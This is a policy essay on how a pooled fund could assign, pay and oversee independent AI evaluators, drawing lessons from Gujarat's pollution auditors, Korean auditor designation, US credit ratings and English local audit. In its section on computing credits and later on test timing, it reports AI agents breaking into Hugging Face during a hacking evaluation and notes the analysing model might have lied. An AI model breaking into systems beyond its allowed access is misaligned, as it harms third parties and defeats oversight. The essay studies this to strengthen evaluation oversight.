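Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 small and medium-sized plants that needed a private audit in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly chose 233 plants for the new system and left 240 in the old one. The new system changed four things:

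- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, giving each firm a number of plants in proportion to its audit teams.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, then roughly $950, which covered the cost of a proper audit.
- Engineering colleges measured a random 20 per cent of the readings again, without warning. These repeat measurements are called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the back-checks earned more.

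Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked plants in the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but the colleges found that 59 per cent did. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the back-check readings. Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the colleges did. The new system reduced this gap by 23 points, or about 80 per cent.

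The improvement appeared within individual audit firms, so better auditors don't explain it. Nine of the 42 firms in the first year worked in both systems at once, as did 15 of the 34 in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports across the two systems and found that those under the new system were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance. This is encouraging for an evaluation fund, which would have to hire many organisations that developers used to pay, because those organisations may report more honestly once their incentives change.

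Some false reporting continued under the new system, where 39 per cent of auditors' particulate readings were just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the back-checks. The new system also had no significant effect on whether plants submitted their audits. About 30 per cent of plants filed no report in a typical year.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also had pollution levels 0.21 standard deviations lower on average. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary, which puts pollutants with different units on a common scale.) Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the old system, and it fell to 0.11 when the researchers capped the most extreme 1 per cent of readings.

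The dirtiest plants made almost all the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The regulator usually reserved its harshest penalties, such as closure or cutting off electricity, for extreme violations, so plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. Similarly, more honest AI evaluations might do little to change a developer's behaviour unless a regulator, insurer or customer acts on them.

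A second part of the experiment supports this reading. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a separate report for one of the experiment's funders, covers a larger sample, half of which the regulator inspected more often. Inspections rose from about 1.4 to 3.1 a year, which led to more citations and warnings but did not significantly increase costly penalties or reduce pollution.

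### Why no single element gets the credit

The researchers introduced random assignment, fixed pay and back-checks together, so the experiment measured their combined effect. There were too few plants to test each one separately.

The elements probably also depended on each other. If the plants had still chosen their auditors, they could have shopped for lenient ones even with a fixed fee. Back-checks alone would have been a weak deterrent, because leniency would still have brought in business. With random assignment but no back-checks, an auditor could have collected the higher fee and invented the readings, or taken a bribe from the plant.

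Some separate evidence suggests that the bonus had an effect. Auditors in the new system reported falling pollution levels during the first year, and the reported levels jumped when the bonus began at the start of the second. But all of these auditors became eligible for the bonus at the same time, so something else that changed then could have caused the jump.

Advocates of a pooled fund therefore cannot cite the Gujarat experiment as proof that random assignment or pooled payment works by itself. A fund that assigned evaluators at random but never repeated an evaluation would be adopting a part of the package that has not been tested alone. Most proposals for AI leave out at least one part. For example, the Federation of American Scientists memo recommends neutral assignment, but a neutral intermediary could assign evaluators without choosing them at random.

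### From Gujarat to India's national rules

In 2015 Gujarat's regulator extended random assignment of auditors across the state. Software now assigns them, so neither auditors nor officials can influence who audits which plant, and industry pays a fixed cost for each audit, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, a research centre whose members ran the experiment. Duflo and colleagues had measured the effects over only two years and warned that these might weaken later, for instance if the people doing back-checks began to collude with auditors.

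India's environment ministry then issued national Environment Audit Rules on 29 August 2025. According to TaxTMI, an Indian tax and legal information service, an agency certifies and registers auditors and monitors their performance, and registered auditors are assigned work at random. The rules also prohibit conflicts of interest and allow the authorities to suspend or bar auditors.

The national rules leave important details open. *Corporate Affairs Bulletin* (2025), a legal newsletter, notes that later guidelines are to settle how the random assignment works and what auditors charge. If the fee is too low to pay for proper measurements, auditors will again have a reason to skip them. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* also criticises the rules for gaps in transparency and in the division of authority, which it expects to undermine the auditors' credibility. India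 has made random assignment national policy, but the rest of the Gujarat package is less certain.

### Designated auditors in South Korea

South Korea assigns financial auditors, whose work is closer to a complex AI evaluation than measuring smoke is. Under a law that took effect in 2018, after a huge accounting fraud at the shipbuilder Daewoo, a listed company chooses its own auditor for six years, and then the financial regulator chooses one for the next three. Samsung Electronics had to replace the firm that had audited it for about four decades.

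The regulator ranks companies by size, scores audit firms largely on the number and experience of their accountants, and matches the two lists. This keeps a small audit firm from being assigned Samsung, but it makes assignments easier to predict than a lottery would.

Most of the early research concerns an older Korean scheme, under which the regulator designated auditors for companies that showed warning signs such as heavy debt. Kim and Yi (2009), in *Does Auditor Designation by the Regulatory Authority Improve Audit Quality?*, examined discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that depends on managers' judgement. Companies with designated auditors reported lower discretionary accruals than companies that chose their own, which suggests that designated auditors let managers inflate profits less. But the regulator had picked these companies for their warning signs, so they differed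 from the others in ways that statistics may not fully correct. Lower accruals can also reflect an auditor's caution rather than its accuracy.

Jeong, Jung and Lee (2005) found that designated auditors charged higher fees. Some of the extra money may have paid for more work, but companies also had little bargaining power because they could not choose another auditor. In Korea, the company still negotiates the fee with its designated auditor and pays it. A pooled fund would avoid this problem by setting the fee itself.

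Business groups have also steadily opposed the Korean scheme, complaining about fees and about auditors who do not know their industry. In 2023 the regulator kept the six-plus-three-year cycle, saying it had too little data to judge the effects. A year later the government announced that it would exempt companies with good corporate governance. Similar exemptions would be risky for an evaluation fund, because developers would lobby to qualify and the fund would lose its check on those that succeeded.

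### Why the United States did not assign credit ratings

The United States came close to assigning credit rating agencies after the 2008 financial crisis. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Al Franken and Roger Wicker. The amendment would have created a board, with investors in the majority, to choose which agency gave the first rating to a structured financial product, such as a security built from many mortgages. Banks could have bought further ratings but could not have chosen the first agency.

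The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, weakened this plan. Section 939F required the SEC to study the question and then set up an assignment system if it found one "necessary or appropriate". The SEC's staff published their study in December 2012 and recommended a public discussion, which took place in May 2013. The SEC adopted other rules on rating agencies' conflicts of interest in 2014 but never set up the assignment system.

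Opponents had argued during the study that an agency with a guaranteed share of the work would have less reason to produce good ratings. If the board instead gave more work to accurate agencies, it would need a fair measure of accuracy, and ratings can take years to prove right or wrong. Opponents also argued that investors might treat an assigned rating as government-approved, that board members could have conflicts of interest, and that the system would cost money and might delay the sale of securities.

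The objection about quality is serious for AI too, because evaluators might relax once their work was guaranteed. Gujarat addressed it with back-checks and bonuses, which worked because a college could measure the same chimney a few days later. A prediction about mortgages over 20 years is much harder to check. AI evaluation falls somewhere in between, because a second team can repeat a test of hacking ability within weeks, but nobody can quickly check an estimate of the chance that a model will cause a disaster.

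The SEC also had an alternative that let banks keep choosing the agency. Its rules already required a bank that hired one agency to give the same information to any other agency that wanted to publish an unsolicited rating. Few agencies published these ratings, since nobody paid them to. Giving a second AI evaluator access to a model would have the same weakness unless the fund also paid for the evaluation.

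Section 939F also let the SEC decide whether assignment was needed, so opponents only had to persuade the SEC to do nothing. A law creating an evaluation fund could avoid this by requiring assignment from a fixed date and leaving only the details to the regulator.

### What differs for AI

The Gujarat experiment had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms, and more auditors volunteered than the new system had work for. An auditor might never see the same plant again, so neither had much reason to build a relationship. The example fund has only five developers and eight evaluators, so they would meet repeatedly under any assignment rule. An evaluator might also examine Developer A in March and its closest rival in May, so it would need to keep its knowledge of the two separate.

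Surprise is also harder to achieve. An engineer can turn up at a factory and take a sample, but an evaluator cannot test an unreleased model until the developer provides access. Before granting deeper access, the developer may want to check the evaluator's staff and computers. If leading developers release a new model about every two months, a last-minute draw could use up much of the testing time.

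Some of these differences weaken the case for assignment. A few well-known evaluators may produce better reports than many obscure ones, because each has more of a reputation to lose. Duflo and colleagues make this point about audit markets but add that American experience shows a concentrated market still needs oversight.

AI evaluations are also less certain measurements than Gujarat's pollution audits. Gujarat's auditors and back-checkers used the same equipment and procedures, so a large difference between their readings suggested dishonesty or carelessness. Two competent AI evaluators can disagree about a model because one wrote better prompts or gave it better tools. If the fund changed evaluators with every release, a developer's results could rise or fall because of the evaluator rather than the model.

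### A worked draw for one cyber evaluation

In the example fund, Developer A plans to release a model that needs a cyber evaluation, a test of the model's hacking ability. Four of the fund's eight evaluators have the skill to run it, but the conflict rules exclude two of them because they have recent contracts with Developer A.

| Evaluators in the draw | Number | Chance that Developer A guesses the winner |
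|---|---|---|
| All on the list | 8 | 12.5% |
| Those with cyber skills | 4 | 25% |
| Those with cyber skills and no recent contract with Developer A | 2 | 50% |
| The same, if one is busy | 1 | 100% |

The case in the last row would be common. If each of the two remaining evaluators were too busy a quarter of the time, independently of the other, both would be free in only 56 per cent of cases. In 38 per cent only one would be free, so there would be no real draw, and in the other 6 per cent neither would be free.

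Developer A could also influence the result by giving a consulting contract to one of the two remaining evaluators. The conflict rules would then exclude that evaluator and leave the other as the only choice. Banning every evaluator on the list from taking fees from levy payers would prevent this.

A draw between two evaluators would still have some value. Developer A could easily guess who might be assigned, but it could not make either evaluator's next job depend on a lenient report. The main reason to take the choice away from developers is to end that dependence, and a predictable draw does so as long as the developer doesn't control the list. The fund would lose surprise, which matters mainly if the developer would use advance notice to pressure an evaluator or prepare for the tests that evaluator favours.

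### Pairs and secret draws

One remedy is to send two organisations. If the fund drew one of the two remaining specialists to lead and one of the four evaluators without cyber skills to assist, there would be eight possible pairs, and Developer A would guess the right one only one time in eight. But it would still guess the lead half the time. The assistant could check that the lead ran the agreed tests and that the conclusions followed from the results, but it could not easily tell whether a technical test was too weak.

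The fund could instead send both specialists. Developer A would know its evaluators in advance, but it would have to win over two organisations, each able to see if the other softened a finding. This would cost more and leave no independent specialist to repeat the evaluation later. With so few evaluators, the fund should probably keep this option for the most dangerous models.

Keeping the chosen evaluator's name secret would help for a short time. The fund could hold the draw early and tell only the winner, so that Developer A could not approach the evaluator while it prepared its tests. Developer A would learn the name when the evaluator asked for access. Developer A also needs a chance to object to conflicts of interest, but the fund could ask developers once a year, before any draw, whether they object to any evaluator on the list. Developers would then not need to learn the name early.

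If the draw is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the fund really drew lots. Staff could redraw until they liked the result, which would amount to choosing the evaluator themselves. To prevent this, the fund could deposit a sealed, numbered list of candidates with an auditor, then pick from it using a random number that a public source publishes at a set time. After the evaluation, the auditor could open the list and confirm the result.

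### Rotation and the knowledge it loses

The fund could also hold the lottery less often and assign an evaluator to a developer for several years. The evaluator would learn the developer's systems, complete the security checks once and be ready before each release. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments longer than a year may be better in complex settings, where an auditor must first learn a client's books.

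Longer terms could save a lot of staff time. Suppose a new evaluator needs ten extra weeks to learn how a developer works, and the developer releases six models a year. This learning would add about 1.7 weeks to each evaluation under a one-year term and about 0.6 weeks under a three-year term. These figures are invented, but the fund could measure the real ones during its first few assignments.

Evidence from financial auditing suggests that losing an auditor's knowledge of a company can do more harm than a long relationship between the two. In *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, Carcello and Nagy (2004) found that fraud was more likely in the first three years of an auditor's work for a company, with no sign that it became more likely after many years. This weakens the case for short terms, though it doesn't prove that new auditors miss more fraud, since dishonest companies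 may be the ones that change auditors.

Three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of making companies change their audit firm regularly. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 instead requires the firm to change the lead partner on a company's audit every five years, so the firm keeps its knowledge of the company. An AI evaluator could change its lead tester in the same way, although an organisation with 30 staff may have only one or two people who could take over. Changing the lead also does little if the organisation itself has become too close to the developer.

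Rotation works poorly with only two specialists because they would alternate. Each would review the other's work knowing that its own would be reviewed next, so both might be lenient about the other's mistakes. Adding a third specialist would help more than shortening the term, so spending money on training new cyber evaluators may do more for independence than a cleverer rule.

A good handover can save some of the outgoing evaluator's knowledge. The evaluator could leave its tests and notes with the fund and answer questions for a few months. The successor should run some tests of its own before reading this material, or it may inherit the same blind spots. With each handover, more people learn about the developer's security weaknesses, which is another reason to avoid frequent handovers.

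For routine work, the fund could combine these rules by drawing a lead evaluator for each developer and risk area every two or three years, well before the next release. Developer A would know its evaluator in advance, but the evaluator would have time to prepare. The fund could hold separate draws for repeat evaluations and pay for those evaluations from its reserve. If no eligible evaluator was free, the fund's staff would make the selection and publish their reasons.

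### Dividing control of the draw

With a separate accreditor in charge of the list of evaluators, the fund would describe the job and run the lottery. The lottery may need only simple software. Duflo and colleagues told the regulator in Gujarat that it could assign auditors with a spreadsheet.

The job description is the easiest part of this process to manipulate. If the fund's staff asked for experience with one kind of hacking test, they could narrow the draw to a single favoured evaluator without changing the list. The board could prevent this by fixing broad skill categories once a year, before anyone knew which models would be evaluated. If staff wanted a narrower requirement for a job, an outside expert would have to agree that the test could not be done without it.

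## How should evaluators be paid?

A lottery can stop evaluators from competing for a developer's favour, but the fund must still decide how to pay the winner. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. A pooled fund ends the most direct dependence, but an evaluator that is paid too little may still skip tests, even if nobody pressures it.

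### Four ways to pay

| Method | What it rewards | What it neglects | Who could afford to accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee per evaluation | Finishing on time and within budget | Extra tests when something looks wrong | Evaluators with savings or other income to cover an overrun |
| Hourly or cost-based contract | Time spent on the work | Speed and economy | Most evaluators, if the fund pays part of the money in advance |
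| Multi-year core grant | Permanent staff and long-term research | The number and quality of individual reports | Almost any evaluator, including new ones |
| Accuracy bonus | Findings that a second evaluator can confirm | Questions that nobody can check | Evaluators whose basic pay already covers their costs |

A fixed fee suits predictable work, such as running an established biology test on a new model. The evaluator keeps whatever it doesn't spend, so it gains from working efficiently but also from cutting corners. Gujarat paired its fixed fee with back-checks to discourage cutting corners.

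Under a fixed fee, the evaluator also bears the cost if the job grows. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR staff and a contractor planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice to work with more data. An evaluator paid a fixed fee for two days would have had to work the other four at its own expense or publish a weaker report.

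METR could absorb the extra days because donors pay its staff. A small firm that relies on fees might not be able to, especially because good testers are expensive. Barnes has explained that METR has to compete with frontier developers for staff.

Under a cost-based contract, the fund would pay for any overrun. This suits open-ended investigations, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to adjust their scope as issues emerge. However, the evaluator earns more by working slowly, so the fund would need a spending limit. Whoever can raise that limit could also end an awkward investigation by refusing to raise it. The contract could reduce this risk by letting the evaluator extend the work once, by up to a quarter, without permission.

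A core grant pays for an organisation rather than a particular job. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million general support grant in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). That is about three times what an average evaluator in the example fund receives in a year. A core grant lets an evaluator hire permanent staff and build tests before a developer announces a model. But the evaluator receives the same money whether it completes two evaluations or ten, and it may become anxious to please the fund as the grant nears its end.

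An accuracy bonus pays an evaluator more when a back-check supports its findings. Kalkar and colleagues say that evaluators should not earn more for a favourable result or for discovering more failures. A bonus can satisfy both rules if it depends only on whether the report was accurate, not on whether it was reassuring or alarming. In their design the fund administrator never sees the findings, so the designation and oversight body could compare the evaluator's report with the back-check and tell the administrator only how much to pay.

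The fund should pay a fee that covers the cost of the evaluation, and any bonus should be extra. Suppose an evaluation costs $90,000 and the fund pays $80,000 plus a bonus of up to $20,000. The evaluator loses money unless it earns at least half the bonus, so a small evaluator may refuse the job or avoid any finding that a second team might dispute.

The fund could combine these methods. In the example fund, an evaluator that receives the average $7.5 million a year might get $3 million from a three-year core grant, $4 million from fees and up to $500,000 in bonuses. The fees could be fixed for routine tests and based on cost for investigations. The grant would cover 40 per cent of the evaluator's income, enough to keep a core staff between jobs, but the evaluator would still have to do evaluations to stay in business.

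### Computing credits

Computing needs separate treatment because evaluators often get it free from the developer. METR took no payment for its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, but it accepted free credits for OpenAI's models and estimates that it used roughly $400,000 worth in six days. The $400,000 figure appears in both METR's own report and Stan (2026), *California is deciding who may verify AI*.

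METR needed the credits for its investigation. The evidence included about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long. METR used AI agents to read most of this material and concluded that it could not have done the investigation in the time available without them.

The credits still made METR dependent on OpenAI. OpenAI controlled how fast METR could work by limiting how many tokens it could use per minute. At METR's request, OpenAI raised this limit from 40 million to 180 million and then 400 million. If OpenAI had refused, METR would have had to examine less of the evidence or take longer. OpenAI could also be less generous next time if it disliked the report.

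METR said it was aware that its conduct might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this affected "judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redacting the report. It stood by its substantive conclusions. METR was describing its working relationships in general, but these include free credits.

The credits also tied METR to OpenAI's products. METR analysed the transcripts with GPT-5.6 Sol, and agents running on that model had taken part in the incident. METR noticed no lies in Sol's analysis but could not rule them out. A rival's model would have been more independent, but OpenAI might have objected to sending confidential transcripts to a competitor. An open model running on computers at OpenAI's offices could have avoided both problems, if it was good enough.

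Free credits can also weaken financial control. Thieves stole one of METR's keys in March 2026 and used it for three weeks, consuming credits worth about $600,000. METR said nobody noticed sooner partly because it wasn't paying for the tokens and so had no natural ceiling on spending. It has since added spending alerts where possible.

The fund could buy credits from developers, but some of the levy would then return to the companies that paid it. If Developer A contributed $12 million and the fund bought $1 million of its credits, Developer A would get back a twelfth of its contribution, less the cost of the computing. The law could instead require each developer to give the fund a set amount of computing, at a guaranteed speed, for testing that developer's models. The fund would pass this on to evaluators, so they would not have to ask the developer for favours.

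The fund could give evaluators cash for the computing they need for analysis and let them choose the supplier. Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI a separate $600,000 computing budget in July 2026, which is a precedent for a funder other than a developer paying this cost. That budget would have covered METR's Hugging Face investigation with $200,000 left over.

### When does honesty pay?

A simple model shows how payment and back-checks work together. Suppose an evaluator has found a serious problem and can either report it honestly or soften the report. Honesty pays if

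**qB ≥ dV + G**

where

- *q* is the chance of a back-check;
- *B* is what the evaluator loses if the back-check catches it softening the report;
- *d* is the drop in its chance of renewal after an unfavourable report;
- *V* is the value of renewal;
- *G* is whatever else it gains by pleasing the developer, such as free credits or consulting work.

The left side is the expected penalty for softening the report, and the right side is the expected gain. In an invented example, renewal is worth $2 million, an unfavourable report cuts the chance of renewal by 40 percentage points, the other gains from softening are worth $200,000, and the fund back-checks one evaluation in five. Under the developer-pays model, the evaluator expects to gain $1 million by softening the report, of which $800,000 comes from the better chance of renewal. The penalty must therefore be at least $5 million, since the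 evaluator has only a one-in-five chance of losing it.

If a fund makes renewal independent of the findings, *d* falls to zero, only the $200,000 remains, and a penalty of $1 million is enough. The smaller penalty matters because an evaluator can't lose more than it has. If the most it could lose were $2 million, keeping it honest would require back-checks on half of all evaluations under the developer-pays model, compared with one in ten under the fund.

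These figures assume that a back-check always catches a softened report and never faults an honest one. If it catches only half of softened reports and wrongly faults one honest report in ten, honesty reduces the chance of a penalty by 40 percentage points instead of 100, so the penalty must be proportionally larger.

| Assumptions | Penalty needed under developer-pays | Penalty needed if the fund makes *d* zero |
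|---|---|---|
| One evaluation in five back-checked, no errors | $5 million | $1 million |
| One in ten back-checked, no errors | $10 million | $2 million |
| One in five back-checked, half of softened reports caught | $10 million | $2 million |
| The same, and one honest report in ten wrongly faulted | $12.5 million | $2.5 million |

*d* can be above zero even with a fund. Suppose a three-year core grant of $3 million a year is up for renewal, so *V* is $9 million. If the fund's officials dislike controversy and an unfavourable report reduces the chance of renewal by only 10 percentage points, the evaluator stands to lose $900,000. With the other $200,000 added, the penalty would have to be $5.5 million, more than under the developer-pays model. Large grants therefore need strong protection at renewal. The fund could decide on renewal a year before each grant ends, using published criteria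 that exclude whether findings were favourable.

The model also treats an evaluator as a single person who cares only about money. An evaluator's director might want an honest report while its lead tester hopes for a job at Developer A. Many evaluators also care about safety or their professional reputation and would be honest even without the threat of a large penalty. The model also leaves out careless work, which can save an evaluator money even if it has no wish to please anyone. And it covers only reports that are too lenient. If a fund under public pressure preferred alarming results, evaluators would have a reason to exaggerate.

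### Judging accuracy without a true answer

Most seriously, the model assumes that someone can tell whether a report was accurate. Positive findings are the easiest to check, because a second team can repeat the steps, such as those an AI system used to break into a test network. A report that the system failed is harder to check. If a second team succeeded with better prompts, that would not prove the first evaluator was dishonest.

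A bonus for agreement could reward two evaluators for giving the reassuring answer they both expected. It could also be denied to an evaluator that found a rare danger because the other missed it. The oversight body should let both teams examine each other's evidence before it decides on the bonus, and should reward a finding that the second team can reproduce, even if that team missed it at first.

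The fund could also test evaluators on cases with a known answer, by planting a weakness in a model and checking whether the evaluator finds it. This would test skill more than honesty, because an evaluator that recognised the test would have no reason to hide the weakness to please a developer. The fund would need a developer's help to make the test look like an ordinary job.

The fund could also measure evaluators' accuracy by scoring their predictions. For example, an evaluator could state the probability that outsiders will break a safeguard within six months. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90 per cent scores 0.01 if outsiders break the safeguard and 0.81 if they don't. An evaluator gets the best expected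 score by stating the probability it believes.

This method needs many predictions with clear outcomes, so it cannot measure the accuracy of a warning about a single catastrophe. A developer might also read the report and fix the safeguard, which would make a good forecast look wrong. The fund could score only predictions about versions the developer has not changed.

For other findings, such as those from METR's investigation, reviewers may be able to judge only the quality of the work. METR disclosed that it took some time to notice errors its AI agents had made, and that it could check only part of their work. A reviewer could examine whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions and whether METR stated its doubts clearly, but could not calculate how accurate the report was.

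The fund should therefore keep bonuses small and limit them to questions that a second team can answer. It should save heavy penalties for invented results, hidden conflicts of interest and tests that an evaluator claimed to have run but didn't. Otherwise, evaluators might protect themselves by writing reports too vague for a second team to contradict.

### The warning from English local audit

England has tried a similar system for auditing local government. In 2015 Public Sector Audit Appointments (PSAA), a company set up by the Local Government Association, took over from the Audit Commission, a public body that the government had abolished. PSAA appointed auditors for councils, police and fire bodies and set the audit fees. From the 2018/19 accounts these bodies could opt out and choose their own auditors, but 98 per cent stayed in the scheme. Bodies in the scheme could not punish a critical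 auditor by hiring another, which protected auditors' independence much as a pooled fund would protect evaluators'.

It also drove fees down. The Audit Commission had already cut them by up to 40 per cent in 2012 and by a further 25 per cent for 2015/16. PSAA's 2017 tender gave price and quality equal weight, and fees fell by another 23 per cent for 2018/19. A council that received all three cuts in full would have paid about £35,000 for an audit that once cost £100,000.

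Punctuality then collapsed, according to PSAA's annual figures.

| Accounts for | Deadline for audited accounts | Audits completed on time |
|---|---|---|
| 2016/17 | 30 September | 95% |
| 2017/18 | 31 July | 87% |
| 2018/19 | 31 July | 57% |
| 2019/20 | 30 November | 45% |
| 2020/21 | 30 September | 9% |
| 2021/22 | 30 November | 12% |
| 2022/23 | 30 September | 1% |

In September 2020 Sir Tony Redmond published an independent review that the ministry responsible for local government had asked him to lead. He found that fees were at least 25 per cent below what auditors needed to do the work properly. He also criticised the lack of a single body to coordinate the system and recommended creating one to appoint, oversee and regulate local auditors.

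Low fees only partly explain the late audits. After the two earlier cuts, auditors still finished 95 per cent of the 2016/17 audits on time, although they may have been relying on experienced staff who later left. The government also brought the deadline forward by two months for 2017/18, and the pandemic disrupted later audits. The National Audit Office's *MHCLG advances devolution plans with expansion of Strategic Authorities* (2026) attributes the delays to longstanding problems in the audit market, including a lack of capacity, and to the need to audit increasingly complex accounts to higher standards. These explanations are compatible with low fees being a cause, because a fee that was adequate for a simple audit becomes too low when the regulator expects more work.

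Paying more did not quickly solve the problem. PSAA gave quality 80 per cent of the weight in its next tender, and fees rose by about 150 per cent for 2023/24. By then the backlog was so large that the government set legal cut-off dates, which led auditors to close hundreds of audits without an opinion. In June 2026 the National Audit Office again declined to give an opinion on the accounts of the whole public sector, citing the crisis in local government accounting (Eichler, *Government accounts disclaimed again over local audit gaps*, 2026). PSAA's chair, Bill Butler, warned MPs about local audit the same month (Lepper, *Survey reveals audit still struggling*, 2026).

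The government at first resisted Redmond's call for a single body, but it launched a Local Audit Office in December 2026. The office will appoint and oversee auditors and set their standards, and it will take on its full responsibilities in stages until April 2027, according to Eichler's *New Local Audit Office launched to oversee council accounts* (2026). Ministers can also ask it to examine authorities that are persistently late or produce inadequate accounts. It is too early to tell whether the change works. The government is consulting on how to use or return any surplus that PSAA holds, according to MHCLG's *Overhauling the local audit system* (2026).

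An AI fund could repeat these mistakes. Evaluators' staff can earn more at developers, just as auditors can at private companies, and new rules could make each evaluation more demanding. The fund should measure what evaluations cost and revise its fees every year. It should also watch for early signs of shortage, such as evaluators turning down jobs, because raising fees cannot quickly produce more experienced testers.

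England's experience also points to a risk in dividing power among several bodies, as Kalkar and colleagues propose. Redmond found that such a division left nobody in charge of local audit as a whole. A fund could keep the powers separate but give one body a legal duty to monitor delays and publish a plan when evaluators are in short supply.

### Contract terms

The fund's contract with an evaluator should promise payment regardless of the findings, even if the evaluator reports that the evidence was insufficient. It should also cover delays that the developer causes. If the fund pays only when the evaluator reaches milestones, the developer could delay those payments by withholding data the evaluator needs. The fund could prevent this financial harm by paying for the time the evaluator's staff spend waiting. It could then recover the cost from the developer if the law or the membership agreement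 allows it.

The fund should not be able to end a contract because a report is unfavourable. A rule against this would be weak on its own, because officials could give another reason. American government contracts often let the buyer terminate "for convenience", without any fault by the supplier. The fund should leave that clause out and could instead list the permitted grounds, such as a serious security breach, an undisclosed conflict of interest or repeated failure to do the agreed work. An independent reviewer would have to confirm the grounds before the contract ended, and the fund would pay for work already done.

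Evaluators may also need help after publication if a developer retaliates against them. Koivula and Tlaie want sanctions against companies that do this. The fund can't impose those sanctions by contract, but it can agree to cover the evaluator's legal costs if a developer sues over a report made in good faith.

Finally, the contract should cover follow-up work. The evaluator may have to answer the developer's objections, explain the findings to a regulator or test whether a fix works. Kalkar and colleagues would limit each finding to the version tested, so an updated model would need another assessment. If evaluators received follow-up money only after finding a problem, they would have a reason to find one. The fund could set aside, for example, 15 per cent of every fee for answering questions and pay it whatever the evaluator found. It could assign larger retests through a separate draw,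 so that reporting a failure would not guarantee the evaluator more work.

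## How should the fund decide what to test?

Good contract terms protect an evaluator that reports honestly, but they don't ensure that it tests for anything important. Before the fund assigns any work, someone must decide which models to cover, which risks to test for, which methods are good enough and when to test. A developer that made any of these decisions would partly control its own evaluation, even if it had no say in choosing the evaluator.

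### Four decisions about scope

| Decision | Who should make it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Which models the fund covers | The law, with a power for the board to add models | Every model that a levy payer releases, and more capable ones that it uses internally |
| Which risks evaluators test for | The law for a required minimum, the board for the rest | Hacking, biology and loss of control every time; fraud against older people this year |
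| Which methods are adequate | A scientific committee | A hacking test must include realistic networks as well as puzzles |
| When a test takes place | The law for fixed events; the fund's staff for incidents, under rules from the board | Before every release, and within ten days of a serious incident |

The evaluator would still write the test plan, choose the individual test items and follow up on anything unexpected. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to record the plan before testing begins and to separate the results of planned tests from anything they find by exploring further.

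The law should specify which models must be tested, because developers would lobby the board for exemptions if it could grant them. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that lawmakers consider how severe and reversible the possible harm is, how independently a system acts, how vulnerable the people it affects are, and whether existing oversight can assess it. The board could add a model that the law had missed, but could not remove one.

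Current laws and bills differ on who chooses the risks. Illinois's SB 315 and the federal FRONTIER AI Act specify catastrophic risks, while Connecticut's pilot uses standards of harm that the state sets. A bill introduced in Ohio in December 2025 would let the verifier choose, and the verifier could then pick the risks it knows best or those whose tests its customers will easily pass. Legislators are better placed to choose, but they are slow to amend statutes. The law should therefore list only the risks that every evaluation must cover and let the board add others each year.

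Whether a method is adequate is a scientific question. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) notes that a hacking exercise can reward puzzle-solving instead of the ability to attack a real network, and that a biology test can measure general knowledge of microbes instead of the ability to build a weapon. A scientific committee could reject tests with these flaws. It should also publish a list of questions that no reliable method can yet answer, so that the board doesn't pay for a precise score that means little.

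Jerry McNerney, the state senator who wrote California's law on verification organisations, has called on AI companies as well as governments to create standards committees, according to Jefferson Public Radio. AI companies should advise the fund's scientific committee in writing but have no vote on it, for the same reasons they should have no vote on the board.

The committee should be less strict about methods for exploratory work. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2025) describes a scale of assessments, from a broad search for possible harms to a narrow test of one question. Established methods suit narrow tests, but requiring them for a broad search could prevent evaluators from finding a risk that nobody has thought of.

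The fund should leave some tests to governments. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) matches tests to the organisations best placed to develop them. The paper recommends that government institutes develop tests of whether a model can give detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, because this work may need classified information. For tests of hacking misuse, or of whether a model helps people use unclassified biological knowledge, it recommends that public bodies fund several outside organisations, which a pooled fund could also do.

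When a model is tested matters as much as what it is tested for. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers as choosing when and how deeply outsiders assess their models, based on what is most likely to produce meaningful results. But a developer that chooses the time can also wait until it has committed to a release date. Fixed legal deadlines avoid this, but they have to be frequent enough to keep up with releases. A developer that releases a model every two months would release about six between annual Illinois audits and about three between the assessments that the FRONTIER AI Act would require.

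Testing only before release would also come too late for some risks. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, when no customer was involved. The law could therefore require a test before a developer gives a new model broad access to tools or the internet for internal use. After release, a model can become more dangerous even if its developer changes nothing. Britain's AI Security Institute, AISI, notes that outsiders may build new software for running agents or discover new ways around safeguards. The fund's staff should be able to order a new test when either happens.

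### Catastrophic risks or everyday harms?

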